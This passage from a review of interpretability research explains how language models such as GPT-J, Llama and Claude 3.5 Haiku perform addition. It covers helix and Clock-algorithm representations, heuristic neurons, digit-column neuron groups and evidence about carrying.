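A curve with enough terms can fit almost anything, so Kantamneni and Tegmark used patching to test whether the models use the helix. Suppose GPT-J is given 20+59. Replacing its activity at the token 20 with its activity for 36 should raise the score of 95, the answer to 36+59. They measured this rise, then repeated the swap using only the helix's reconstruction of the activity for 36. If the helix leaves out something the model needs, the reconstruction should raise the score much less than the real activity does.

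| What they patched in for the first number | Largest average rise in the right answer's score, over all layers |
|---|---|
| The model's full activity | 8.34 |
| Helix: four circles and a line | 7.21 |
| Four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The nine directions in which the activity varies most (PCA) | 6.13 |
| A polynomial in a | 3.09 |

The helix achieves 86% of the effect of the full activity. It also does better than principal component analysis (PCA), a general-purpose summary of the same size that assumes nothing about circles. The line adds little, so most of the number information GPT-J uses here is in the circles.

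Two controls make overfitting unlikely. A helix fitted to the numbers in a scrambled order had no causal effect, and a helix fitted to 80% of the numbers still worked on the other 20%. Removing the helix directions from the residual stream hurt GPT-J's performance about as much as removing all of its activity at that token.

The choice of circles is less well supported. Period 2 stood out when the researchers analysed 360 consecutive numbers but disappeared when they analysed 361. They kept it because it mattered in the patching tests. They chose period 100 partly because people count in tens. The helix also fit some other operations, such as integer division, less well.

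GPT-J represents numbers on a line as well as on circles, but the line alone is too imprecise for reliable addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark tried adding along the line directly. It fitted the numbers closely, with an R² of 0.997 (where 1 is perfect), yet for sums up to 100 this method was right less than 20% of the time, against more than 80% for GPT-J itself. A tiny error in position is enough to reach a neighbouring number, and the small circles solve this problem.

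### Four stages in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27, and describe four stages:

1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own tokens.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token.
3. MLP layers 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for a+b, with some help from attention heads.
4. MLP layers 19 to 27, along with a few attention heads, use that helix to raise the score of the right answer.

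GPT-J relies on relatively few of its components to add. Patching 20 of its 448 attention heads gave 84% of the effect of patching them all, and patching 11 of its 28 MLP layers gave 95% of the effect of patching all 28. GPT-J still completed 80% of the prompts with all but about 1% of its neurons held at their average values. The inputs to that 1% rise and fall with a, b and a+b, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Replacing these inputs with fitted waves preserved roughly three quarters of the model's performance.

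The third stage is crucial and the least understood. The Clock algorithm predicts a helix for a+b at the last token, but so do other methods, such as looking up 95 in a table and then encoding it in the model's usual number format. The change between layers is stronger evidence. Up to layer 18, the important neurons mostly respond to a and b separately, while the output of their layers increasingly resembles the helix for a+b. From layer 19, the neurons respond mainly to the sum.

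Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLP layers use the two angle formulas, but they could not isolate that calculation. Some small networks compute the same answer from the same circles using a different method, which Zhong and colleagues called the Pizza algorithm. There is good evidence that GPT-J starts with helices for the two numbers and ends with a helix for their sum, but how it computes that final helix is still a conjecture.

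The evidence for Pythia and Llama is weaker. Both represent the input numbers as helices that pass the patching test, and in both a helix for a+b captures some of the activity at the last token. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that this is enough to conclude that all three models use the Clock algorithm, but they did not trace the attention heads, MLP layers or neurons in Pythia or Llama. The fit at the last token is also noticeably worse for Llama. They think Llama probably uses modified algorithms, perhaps because its MLP layers have a different design. They also point to neurons found in a Llama model by other researchers, who argued that such models add by many small rules.

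Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) supply some of the missing evidence for Llama3.1-8B in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, a study mainly about months, weekdays and hours. They found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer-18 MLP, that matter greatly for addition. Setting these to zero cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero cut it only to 86%.

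The 28 neurons form separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group fires in a repeating pattern as the sum increases, and writes to the circle with the same period. Within a group, the neurons' outputs are like arrows on that circle, which add up to one pointing to the sum's position. In questions about months, when the researchers removed just the two neurons with period 2, the model shifted probability towards neighbouring answers, as expected from the noise argument.

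Llama's MLP design may suit the Clock algorithm, because each neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream and the formulas for adding angles require products such as cos α × cos β. In the simplest version, one reading would depend only on a and the other only on b. Feucht and colleagues found neurons like that for months and hours, but in ordinary addition, both readings depended on both numbers in every neuron.

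### Where the addition happens

GPT-J brings the two numbers together at the last token of the prompt. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the calculation has to happen there by removing as much of the other computation as they could from Llama-3-8B, a close relative of Llama3.1-8B. For the first 15 of its 32 layers, they replaced the activity at each token with an average over many prompts that had the same token in the same place. The token for 36 could still represent 36, but it carried no information about the other numbers. For the next two layers, only the last token could attend to the others. After that, each token could attend only to itself and to a marker at the start of the text.

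The reduced model still correctly answered 99.5% of the three-number sums that the full model got right, so it doesn't need to add the first two numbers at an earlier token and pass on the subtotal. Accuracy was still 95.5% with 59 of the 64 attention heads in the two transfer layers removed, so very few of those heads were essential.

Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, found the same boundary in three-digit sums by patching activity from one sum into another. Up to layer 16, replacing the activity at the last token never transferred the other sum's answer, while replacing it at all the other tokens almost always did. From layer 17 on, the results were exactly the opposite. Attention was still essential in layer 17 but made almost no difference from layer 18 on. Yan numbers the layers from 1, so this is the same point where Mamidanna and colleagues found that the last token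 had all the information needed for the answer.

These results narrow down where the model could compute a carry. Once the numbers have arrived at a single position, the model has about 15 layers left, which is plenty for a carry. But it would have to compute the carry at that position, mainly in the MLP layers, rather than by passing digits between tokens.

The results are less clear for other models and prompts. For two-number addition, a similar reduced network reproduced 65% of GPT-J's correct answers and 62% of Pythia's, and both models needed more layers to transfer the numbers. The reduced Llama model handled requests such as "the sum of A and B is" but failed almost completely on word problems and Python code. The full model may still add in the same place in those cases but need the earlier layers to understand the question. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026)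 found that, in three Llama models, probes at the final token could read the answer from about the same layer for symbols, code and word problems.

### How common the circles are

Periodic number representations also appear in other models. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) examined number embeddings, the vectors with which number tokens enter the network. Earlier probes, which assumed that numbers lie along a line, identified them poorly. A probe built from waves identified numbers it had not seen in training with near-perfect accuracy in most of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models tested.

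Kadlčík and colleagues also found that how well a model represents numbers affects its arithmetic. In a small Llama model, their probe misread the embeddings of 0, 4, 977 and 999. They adjusted these embeddings to fit the wave pattern better, and the model's error rate on additions involving those numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%.

In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared eight models from the same three families and found that all shared the same 63 strongest frequencies. The pattern also lasts beyond the embeddings. In six models, wave-based probes could usually read a number in ordinary text with more than 90% accuracy, though accuracy was lower in the first and last layers.

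However, a repeating pattern does not guarantee that a model can use it. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found strong waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, including some that are not transformers. They found the same waves in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text, probably because people write round numbers more often than others.

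Fu and colleagues trained probes to read a number's last digit from its embedding, to test whether the waves were usable. Probes on a transformer's embeddings scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Probes on an LSTM, an older type of network trained on the same text, scored about 0, although its waves were stronger. The LSTM's embeddings for numbers with different last digits differed on average, but those for numbers with the same last digit varied so much that the groups overlapped. A spike in a frequency plot is therefore poor evidence of a Clock algorithm unless patching or a similar test supports it.

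Models can add well without readable circles in their embeddings. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the largest that Kadlčík and colleagues tested from that family, barely showed the wave pattern in its embeddings, yet it made errors on only 0.05% of additions. Fu and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch on sums in which every number was a single token. One of them learned to solve sums it had not seen, even though probes could not read last digits from its embeddings. In both cases the evidence covers only the embeddings, so circles might still form in later layers.

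### The Clock algorithm and the schoolbook account

Kantamneni and Tegmark did not ask GPT-J to explain its answers, so the Clock algorithm is compared here with the schoolbook account rather than with a self-report. The algorithm matches the first commitment of that account, separate columns, only for the units digits. The circle of period 10 handles these on their own, as a pupil's units column does. No circle does the same for the tens digits. A representation of the tens digit alone would stay the same from 30 to 39 and change at 40, but the position on the circle of period 100 changes with every unit.

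The algorithm doesn't compute the units first either, because the calculation on each circle doesn't depend on the others. In GPT-J, the same few MLP layers build the whole helix for the sum, and in Llama3.1-8B the neurons for every period that Feucht and colleagues identified are in a single layer. In GPT-2-XL, the order was closer to the reverse of the school method, which gives the last digit of the answer before its approximate size. Between layers 20 and 30, the model's top prediction was usually wrong but often within 10 of the answer.

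GPT-J's most common addition error is an answer that is ten too low. A pupil who makes this error, such as answering 85 to 36+59, has probably forgotten to carry the one, but the Clock algorithm doesn't need a carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J was failing to carry by checking whether these errors were more common when the units digits add up to 10 or more. They found no significant difference, and concluded that the error more likely arises in the last stage, where neurons that boost the right answer also boost numbers ten above and below it.

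This result rules out failed carries as the main source of the errors, but GPT-J may still carry. A model that always carried correctly and went wrong only when turning its result into an answer could make the same mistakes. Until someone isolates what happens in layers 14 to 18, the main reason to doubt that GPT-J carries is that a model that represents numbers on circles can add without carrying.

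## Do models use one algorithm or many small rules?

The Clock algorithm is a single procedure that works for any two numbers. A few months before Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed it for language models, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), working partly with the same models, concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that models rely on a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general procedure or answers recalled from training. This bag is a large collection of simple rules carried by single neurons. Each of these neurons fires for a simple numerical pattern and raises the scores of the answers that fit it.

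### Finding the neurons that matter

Nikankin and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3-8B. They gave it short addition, subtraction, multiplication and division prompts, such as "226−68=", with numbers up to 300. They traced the model's computation only on the prompts it answered correctly.

They first looked for the circuit, the smallest set of components that can do the task. They ran the model on "226−68=" and replaced the output of one attention head or MLP layer at a time with its output on another prompt, such as "21+17=". A component mattered if this made 158, the correct answer, less likely and 38, the other prompt's answer, more likely. Very few attention heads mattered, and each of them copied information from one token to the end of the prompt. Six heads were enough for every operation except multiplication, which needed 20. Most of the remaining computation took place at the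 last token, in the MLP layers of the second half of the network.

To check the circuit, they held every other component at its average value and measured the score of the right answer, as a fraction of the highest score that any token received. They then calculated:

- faithfulness = (circuit − baseline) / (full model − baseline)

The baseline is the same measurement with every component set to its average. The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 across the four operations, so it preserved nearly all of the support for the right answer. Faithfulness does not measure the percentage of problems answered correctly.

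The researchers then patched the neurons in the later MLP layers one at a time. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for high faithfulness, or about 3,200 neurons over 16 layers. Each operation had its own set of neurons, but two operations shared, on average, 54% of their combined neurons.

### From firing patterns to rules

To find out what a neuron does, Nikankin and colleagues plotted how strongly it fired for every pair of numbers and checked which numbers' scores its output raised. One neuron in layer 24 fires for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. Another fires when the two numbers in a subtraction are equal, and raises the score of 0. Ameisen and colleagues later adopted the plotting method for Claude's features.

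Other neurons respond to the numbers in the question but have no obvious effect on the answer. One fires when those numbers are small and raises the scores of seemingly unrelated outputs, including 922, 169 and 322. Nikankin and colleagues think neurons like this prepare information for later layers.

They sorted the rules into five types:

| Type | The neuron fires when | Example |
|---|---|---|
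| Range | A number or the result lies in an interval | The result is between 150 and 180 |
| Modulo | A number or the result leaves a particular remainder | The first number is even |
| Pattern | The digits of a number or the result match a template | 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place |
| Identical operands | The two numbers are equal | 68−68 |
| Multi-result (division only) | The result is one of a few unrelated values | 4, 5 or 7 |

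A program then matched neurons to rules. For each neuron and rule, it listed the problems that fit the rule and an equal number of problems on which the neuron was most active. If the two lists shared at least 60% of their problems, the program matched the neuron to the rule. It matched 91% of the top neurons to at least one rule.

That threshold is lenient for broad rules. For example, the first number is even in half of all problems, so a neuron that fired at random would overlap with the rule "the first number is even" by about 50%. The 91% is therefore good evidence that most of these neurons have a recognisable pattern, but not that each follows its rule strictly.

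### How weak rules add up to 158

Solving 226−68 by the school method requires borrowing twice, because 8 is more than 6 and 6 is more than the 1 left in the tens column. The model's rules don't require borrowing. Each neuron slightly raises the score of 158, along with the scores of many wrong answers, and the model outputs 158 because more rules support 158 than any other number.

The table below shows how this could work with four rules that each add 1 to the score. The first rule belongs to the layer-24 neuron. The other three are invented examples of types that Nikankin and colleagues found, and the equal weights are a simplification.

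| Candidate | 150 to 180 | 130 to 160 | Even | Ends in 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 156 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 157 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Each of the four rules alone leaves many possible answers, but only 158 satisfies all four. In the real model, hundreds of neurons contribute, so the answer can stay the same even if a few fail to fire.

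### Removing the rules

In one test of this explanation, Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons for a single rule to zero. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fit the rule, and by less on other problems. The model still solved most of the affected problems, as expected if several rules support each answer. Some neurons also fail to fire on problems that fit their rule, so zeroing them makes no difference on those problems.

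In the other experiment, the researchers chose which neurons to remove for each problem. For 226−68, they would remove neurons whose rules fit 226, 68 or the answer, 158. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not fit. The researchers could therefore predict from a problem's numbers alone which neurons it depended on. The result also held in Llama-3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, and was clearest in the two Llama models.

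The researchers considered whether the model makes mistakes because too few rules apply to some problems or because the rules that apply give the right answer too little support. They compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The failed problems had more matching neurons on average, which counts against a shortage of rules. The neurons' total support for the right answer was only slightly lower on the failed problems, so weak support is at best a partial explanation.

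A model might also learn some other method first and replace it with rules later. Nikankin and colleagues checked this using copies of Pythia saved throughout its training, starting at step 23,000 of 143,000, the earliest copy that did arithmetic well. The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually from there. At each stage, an average of 79% of the heuristic neurons' contribution came from neurons that would last until the end of training. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero at every stage, so they found no sign of another method that could take over.

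### Which rules matter for ordinary sums

Tracing neurons directly avoids the error nodes left by the method used on Claude, because it needs no imitation of the MLP layers. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced neurons this way in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions. For all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, they estimated how much each neuron contributed to the answer.

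For every possible last digit, at least one neuron's contribution reliably separated sums ending in that digit from the rest. A search for neurons that track the remainder after division by each number from 2 to 9 found one for odd and even sums and one for multiples of 5, but none specific to any other divisor. For 3, 7 and 9, even the best neurons did little better than chance.

This narrows the list of rules. Nikankin and colleagues' catalogue includes remainders after division by 7, 11 and 13, but it covers four operations and a wider range of numbers, and its matching was loose. In ordinary addition, only the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 seem to matter, and these numbers are also the periods of the small circles in the Clock algorithm.

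Arora and colleagues also found neurons for the tens digit of the sum, but their patterns were noisier. They suggest these neurons may track the sum's approximate size instead of computing its tens digit.

Many of the neurons also have uses outside arithmetic. One neuron that contributes to sums ending in 7 has an automatically generated description that includes years ending in 7, in texts about US presidents. The description of a neuron for sums from 60 to 69 includes Lyndon B. Johnson, who was president for much of the 1960s.

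### The same neurons in words and code

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* tested whether models use different rules when a problem is written as a story or a line of code. It ranked the neurons in three Llama models by importance, separately for symbols, word problems and Python code. The rankings overlapped most in the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and less when the researchers included lower-ranked ones. Removing the shared neurons from Llama-3-8B quickly destroyed its support for the right answer, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. This fits the finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku used the same kinds of components for a bare sum and for the same sum in conversation.

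The researchers also tested problems that the model solved in one format but failed in another, copying the activity of the shared neurons from the successful attempt into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% of those in multiplication. Copying random neurons corrected almost none.

The researchers conclude that the failures come from different activity in the same neurons, not from different circuits. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than the percentages make it seem. The copied activity comes from an attempt that reached the right answer, and many of these neurons directly promote that answer. Copying their activity may therefore just insert the answer without revealing what went wrong in the failed attempt.

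The neurons also varied less across formats than the rules assigned to them. For addition, 54% of the shared neurons received the same rule label in all three formats, but the average over the four operations was only 31%. The labels still overlapped far more than expected by chance, so a neuron's role seems to change only partly between formats.

### Attention heads fetch, MLP layers combine

Both the Clock algorithm and the heuristic rules depend on attention heads to gather the numbers and on MLP layers to combine them. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) compared how two older models divide these steps between attention heads and MLP layers. GPT-NeoX-20B solved 97% of the small sums tested and 79% of the larger ones, while GPT-2 XL solved 8% of the small sums and none of the larger ones.

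Researchers converted the residual stream at the last token into a prediction after each attention and MLP step, as if the network had ended there. In GPT-NeoX-20B, each of the two numbers from the question became the top prediction after some attention step in nearly half of the prompts. Neither number appeared among the top predictions after an MLP step. At layer 28 of 44, the predictions became much closer in size to the answer, and for larger sums the exact answer appeared only around layers 35 to 40.

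In GPT-2 XL, by contrast, predictions after attention and MLP steps looked much alike, and the numbers from the question appeared after both. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the division of labour between these steps is crucial for arithmetic, but the two models also differ in size and training, so the comparison cannot show that the division explains the gap. Zhou and colleagues made GPT-2 XL highly accurate by training it further on sums, and a better test would be to check whether the division appears during that training.

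### Is a rule just a wave with a threshold?

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts earlier research into algorithmic and heuristic evidence and presents the two as opposing views. It lists the Clock algorithm as algorithmic and the Fourier features in GPT-2-XL as heuristic. But the Clock algorithm is itself built from Fourier features, so the two views are closer than this classification implies.

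Nikankin and colleagues call Fourier features "only a partial view" of arithmetic, because many other features and rules also help produce the answer. They were responding to the work on GPT-2-XL, when no one had yet proposed that a language model without extra training on sums uses the Clock algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that models do use an algorithm. They see the Clock algorithm as striking evidence that models learn complex mathematical algorithms from ordinary text, but accept that it could be one of several methods.

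A single neuron can fit both descriptions. Suppose a neuron reads the answer's position on the circle of period 100, and fires when cos(2π(n−165)/100) is above 0.58, where n is the answer. It fires for every answer from 150 to 180, like the layer-24 neuron. A neuron that reads the circle of period 10 could fire for every answer ending in 8. The rule describes when such a neuron fires, and the wave describes how it gets that pattern.

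The two descriptions predict different behavior over a wider range of numbers. The neuron with the wave would also fire for answers from 50 to 80 and from 250 to 280, while a neuron that followed a strict range rule would fire only for answers from 150 to 180. Such a neuron would need further input, such as the number's position on the straight line in the helix.

Ameisen and colleagues connected Claude's features to both descriptions. They recognised the features as heuristics of the kind Nikankin and colleagues had found, and the two paths as essentially high-precision and low-precision versions of the Clock algorithm:

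| Information | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Heuristic rules | Clock algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last digit | Features for sums ending in 5 | Modulo and pattern rules | Circles of period 2, 5 and 10 |
| Approximate size | Features for sums near 92 | Range rules | Circle of period 100 and the line |

Claude's features for numbers that start with particular digits, such as 9 or 95, do not fit the last column. Ameisen and colleagues report that Fourier terms cannot describe them. Numbers that start with 9 (9, 90 to 99, 900 to 999 and so on) do not recur at a fixed interval. Llama-3-8B has a similar neuron in its first MLP layer, which fires for numbers near 17 or 170. The numerals 17 and 170 look alike, but the numbers are far apart in size and have different last digits.

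These exceptions support the claim that Fourier features are only part of the mechanism. In GPT-J, fitted waves reproduced most but not all of what the important neurons do, so other parts may also contribute. On the other hand, Ameisen and colleagues warn that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up Claude's computation. Some of the less important features may be side effects of an underlying periodic representation.

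### Where the sum comes from

A rule such as "if the answer ends in 8, make numbers ending in 8 more likely" does not explain how the model found that the answer ends in 8. Much of the heuristic description has this gap. For addition written in symbols, about four fifths of the labels that *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* gives to Llama-3-8B's shared neurons are about the result rather than the numbers in the question.

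Part of that share may come from the matching method. For rules about results, the program multiplies a neuron's activity by its effect on the right answer. A neuron that fired on every problem but raised the scores only of numbers ending in 8 could count as a rule for results ending in 8. Some neurons do fire according to the result, though. In GPT-J, which has simple MLP layers, a neuron can't detect "the sum ends in 5" directly from the two numbers because of the parallelogram constraint, so something earlier in the model must have combined them.

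The Clock algorithm suggests a single procedure, because it builds a representation of the sum before later neurons use it, while Claude's lookup-table features suggest many small rules. The knock-out experiments do not show which is right, because removing neurons that make the right answer more likely would cause errors however the model had found that answer.

The best evidence for a separate adding step comes from Feucht and colleagues. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. When they replaced either the month or the number of months inside the model just before the MLP step in layer 18, the answer changed to match more than 95% of the time. Just after that step, replacing the month mostly no longer changed the answer to match, but replacing the result almost always did. Ordinary sums showed the same pattern.

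The researchers then copied the model's internal result for "six months after August" into an ordinary addition prompt. August is the eighth month, so they expected the answer 14 (6 + 8). In more than 60% of such tests with months, the model gave the expected sum or the sum plus 100. It never answered with a month. The model therefore seems to add the numbers before converting the sum to a month, and to use the same small group of neurons for the addition in both kinds of question. Such a reusable step looks more like part of an algorithm than a set of unrelated rules.

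The Clock algorithm may not be the whole mechanism, though. When the researchers changed the sum by moving its position on the circles, they had to make the waves ten times their normal size. They suggest that these features alone may not fully override the later computation. The Llama evidence could fit a process in which neurons around layer 18 build most of the sum on circles, and many neurons in later layers then make the answers that match it more likely. The Clock algorithm and the heuristic rules would then describe different stages of the same calculation.

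Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the choice of problems. Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers below 100 and added instructions to the prompt, and GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right. Nikankin and colleagues used bare prompts with numbers up to 300, and GPT-J got 23% right. Both groups traced only correct answers, but GPT-J may use a different mix of methods on the harder problems.

The three descriptions agree on several points that contradict the schoolbook account. In each, the model selects the answer by adding evidence about its last digit to evidence about its approximate size. The model gets the size from ranges or positions that represent each number as a whole, without adding the tens digits or first working out the units column. None of the descriptions includes a step that carries a one from the units to the tens.

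However, the heuristic description is more compatible with carrying than the other two are. Nikankin and colleagues found some neurons that respond to a particular tens digit in the answer, such as the 6 in 164. That digit already includes any ten carried from the units, and the rule does not describe how the model computed it.

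## Does any model carry the one internally?

Small transformers trained only on addition carry the one, and researchers have verified how they do it. In general language models such as Llama, researchers have found a carry that a probe can read, but nobody has shown that the model uses it. There is stronger evidence that models handle columns separately, as in the schoolbook method, since different groups of neurons control different digits of the answer in several open models.

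### Separate columns

Claude 3.5 Haiku's lookup of 6 and 9 already computes the units digit separately, so the main question is whether models do the same for the tens digit. The middle digit of a three-digit answer is a better test of this than the tens digit of a two-digit answer such as 95, which is also the leading digit and can usually be determined from an estimate of the sum's size. If the answer is 578, knowing that it is between 500 and 600 and ends in 8 is not enough to determine the 7.

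Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, studied three-digit sums in Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and OLMo 2 7B, which all read and write such numbers as single tokens. They looked for neurons that respond to only one column. A units neuron, for example, should respond similarly to 157+431, 237+361 and 767+211, which all have 7+1 in the units column, and differently to sums with other units digits. They scored every neuron in the relevant MLP layers this way for the units, tens and hundreds, using 1,000 sums without carries.

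They then swapped the activity of one group between two sums. The model answers 578 to 347+231 and 773 to 261+512. When they gave the first sum the units group's activity from the second, the answer became 573, with only the last digit changed. The table shows how often a swap produced exactly the intended answer, in 200 pairs of addition problems:

| Model | Units group | Tens group | Hundreds group |
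|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

These rates are far from perfect, and they come from the best of seven cut-offs for deciding which neurons belong to a group. But a swap that only disrupted the calculation would rarely change one chosen digit and leave the other two unchanged. In Llama-3-8B, swapping the hundreds group raised the probability of the intended answer from 0.23% to 45.79%, and no other answer that mixed the digits of the two sums gained more than about 5 percentage points.

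The units groups were less selective. In Llama-3-8B, swapping the units group also added 10.6 points to the answer in which both the units and the tens had changed. In OLMo 2 it added 11.3 points to the answer in which only the hundreds digit had changed. The groups are also very large, containing about 60% of the MLP neurons in an average layer of Llama-3-8B, compared with about 1.5% in the circuit that Nikankin and colleagues found.

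The swaps show that a group controls a digit of the answer, but not that it adds a column. Without carries, the tens digit of the answer always equals the total of the tens column. The tens group might therefore add 4 and 3, or it might promote answers with a 7 in the middle after other neurons have worked out the sum. Baeumel and colleagues examined the highest-scoring neurons individually and found that many followed rules like those Nikankin and colleagues had described. One neuron in the hundreds group fires for results from 900 to 999. These are all the three-digit results with a hundreds digit of 9, so the neuron's behavior is equally consistent with estimating the size of the sum and with adding the hundreds column.

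### Changing a digit so that it should carry

The same method can test for a carry. Baeumel and colleagues again started from 347+231=578 in Llama-3-8B, but replaced the units group's activity with its activity from 347+415=762, where the units digits, 7 and 5, add up to 12. The swap should turn 578 into 582 if the units group passes on a carry, or into 572 if it sets only the last digit.

Across 200 such pairs, answers like 572 gained the most probability and answers like 582 gained far less. The answer 572 is wrong for both original sums and for 347+235, the sum that the swap in effect created. The model changed the last digit but left the tens digit as it was. Carries from the tens to the hundreds gave the same result. With the tens group's activity from 347+482, the model favoured 528 over 628.

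So the units group does not send the carry, and Baeumel and colleagues suggest that a separate mechanism probably does. Their experiment can't show whether such a mechanism exists. They chose the neurons using sums without carries, so a neuron that responds only to carries could not have been selected. A carry computed outside the swapped neurons would also have kept its original value, which is 0 for 7+1, and the result would again be 572.

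The result also fits poorly with the size-based account. The closest number to 578 that ends in 2 is 582, which is 4 away, while 572 is 6 away. A model that combined an undisturbed estimate of about 578 with a new last digit should have ranked 582 above 572. Either the swap disturbed the estimate, or something in Llama-3-8B fixes the tens digit more firmly than an estimate of size would.

### Units first

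*Addition in Four Movements* covers the order of the calculation. It trained linear probes on each of the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, at the last token of prompts such as "Calculate: 147+255 = ". It also converted each layer's activity into a prediction. Different kinds of information became readable at different depths:

| Information | Layers where it became readable |
|---|---|
| The form of the problem: a+b, b+a or a+a | Early layers, and by layer 14 even for longer numbers than those in training |
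| Whether each column carries | Rising from about layer 14, near 100% by layer 19 |
| The sum | Rising sharply around layer 16, near 100% by layer 19 |
| Each digit of the sum | Rising from the middle layers, stable after about layer 28 |
| The right answer as the top prediction | Layers 23 to 31, most often layer 30 |

This resembles the school method in that the carries appear in the middle layers and the digits afterwards. The school method also works out the carries in sequence, from units to tens to hundreds. In Llama, the probes for these three carries peaked in that order, at about layers 18, 19, and 19 to 20, but the gaps were only about one layer, and all three carries were almost perfectly readable by layer 19.

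The carries and the sum also became readable together, which would happen with almost any method of addition. To test for the sum, *Addition in Four Movements* used ranges of ten consecutive answers, such as 500 to 509. The answers in each range differ only in their last digit, so the probe only had to read that digit. A probe can also work out the carry from the units column using last digits alone, as it did in the invented lookup machine.

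The late appearance of the digits is also doubtful, because it may come from a smaller training set rather than from the model. Probes could tell 500 from 509, which differ only in the last digit, by layer 19, but they could not reliably name the units digit until about layer 28. The probes for sums had 400 examples of each answer, whereas the probes for digits had 1,000 problems in all, or about 100 for each units digit.

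*Addition in Four Movements* warns that the model may not use the information that probes can decode. So even when the probes are accurate, the order in which they succeed is weak evidence about the order of the model's steps.

The evidence is clearer for models that write one digit at a time, because they must write the hundreds digit before the tens and units. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) studied two such models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. It trained probes on each model's internal activity just before the model wrote the hundreds digit of a three-digit sum. The probes identified that digit accurately and the tens digit less well. Their accuracy on the units digit never exceeded 24%, where guessing would give 10%. These models determine the first digit of the answer before they have computed the last, which is the reverse of the order taught in school.

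### A carry from too far away

A model could know that the units overflow without knowing which digit they leave behind. The models' mistakes suggest that they often don't know even that. Baeumel and colleagues propose that these models look ahead by only one digit: when they write the hundreds digit, they take account of the tens column but not the units. If t is the total of the two tens digits and c is the carry from the units, then:

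- carry into the hundreds = 1 if t + c is 10 or more, otherwise 0

A model that computes t but not c can still determine the first digit of most sums. In 147+293, the tens digits add up to 13, so there is a carry regardless of the units, and the answer, 440, starts with 4. In 147+255, the tens digits add up to 9. The units add up to 12, and the carried one raises the tens column to 10 and the hundreds digit from 3 to 4, giving 402. A model that ignores the units can't determine whether the answer starts with 3 or 4.

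The researchers tested 100 sums of each type and measured how often the first digit was right:

| Type of sum | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231+124=355 | 100% | 100% |
| Carry from the units stops at the tens | 236+125=361 | 100% | 99% |
| Tens digits carry by themselves | 252+163=415 | 100% | 99% |
| Tens digits make 9, and the units carry | 246+155=401 | 77% | 81% |
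| Tens digits make 9, and the units don't carry | 256+142=398 | 71% | 86% |

Almost all the mistakes occur where the proposal predicts them. Some are in sums with no carry, which suggests that the models often fail to determine whether there is a carry, rather than just leaving it out. When the tens digits add up to 9, a model with no information about the units would be right only half the time, but these models were right 71 to 86% of the time, so some information about the units must reach the first digit.

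Baeumel and colleagues calculate that a one-digit lookahead should get 97.4% of first digits right, close to the 94.6 to 98.0% they measured. The match is weaker than it looks because the calculation treats all 19 possible column totals as equally common. With random digits, 10% of columns add up to 9, so guessing in those cases would give about 95%. Both models exceeded 97% when the prompt included a solved example.

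In a separate experiment, Baeumel and colleagues, who identified the digit groups, found a similar limit in Gemma 2 9B, which also writes numbers one digit at a time. When the model was about to write the hundreds digit, it had a large group of neurons for the hundreds, a group for the tens that shrank drastically after layer 31, and none for the units. They suggest that the tens group may work out whether the hundreds digit needs a carry.

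Llama-3-8B writes a three-digit answer as one token, and it got nearly every sum in the table right. To test whether it had a similar limit, the researchers gave it six-digit numbers, which it splits into two three-digit tokens, so it has to write the thousands digit before the hundreds, tens and units. It did well on 111,721+111,435, where the carry into the thousands starts in the hundreds column. Its accuracy on the thousands digit fell sharply for sums like 111,382+111,634=223,016, where the carry starts with the 8 and 3 in the tens column and passes through a hundreds column whose digits add up to 9.

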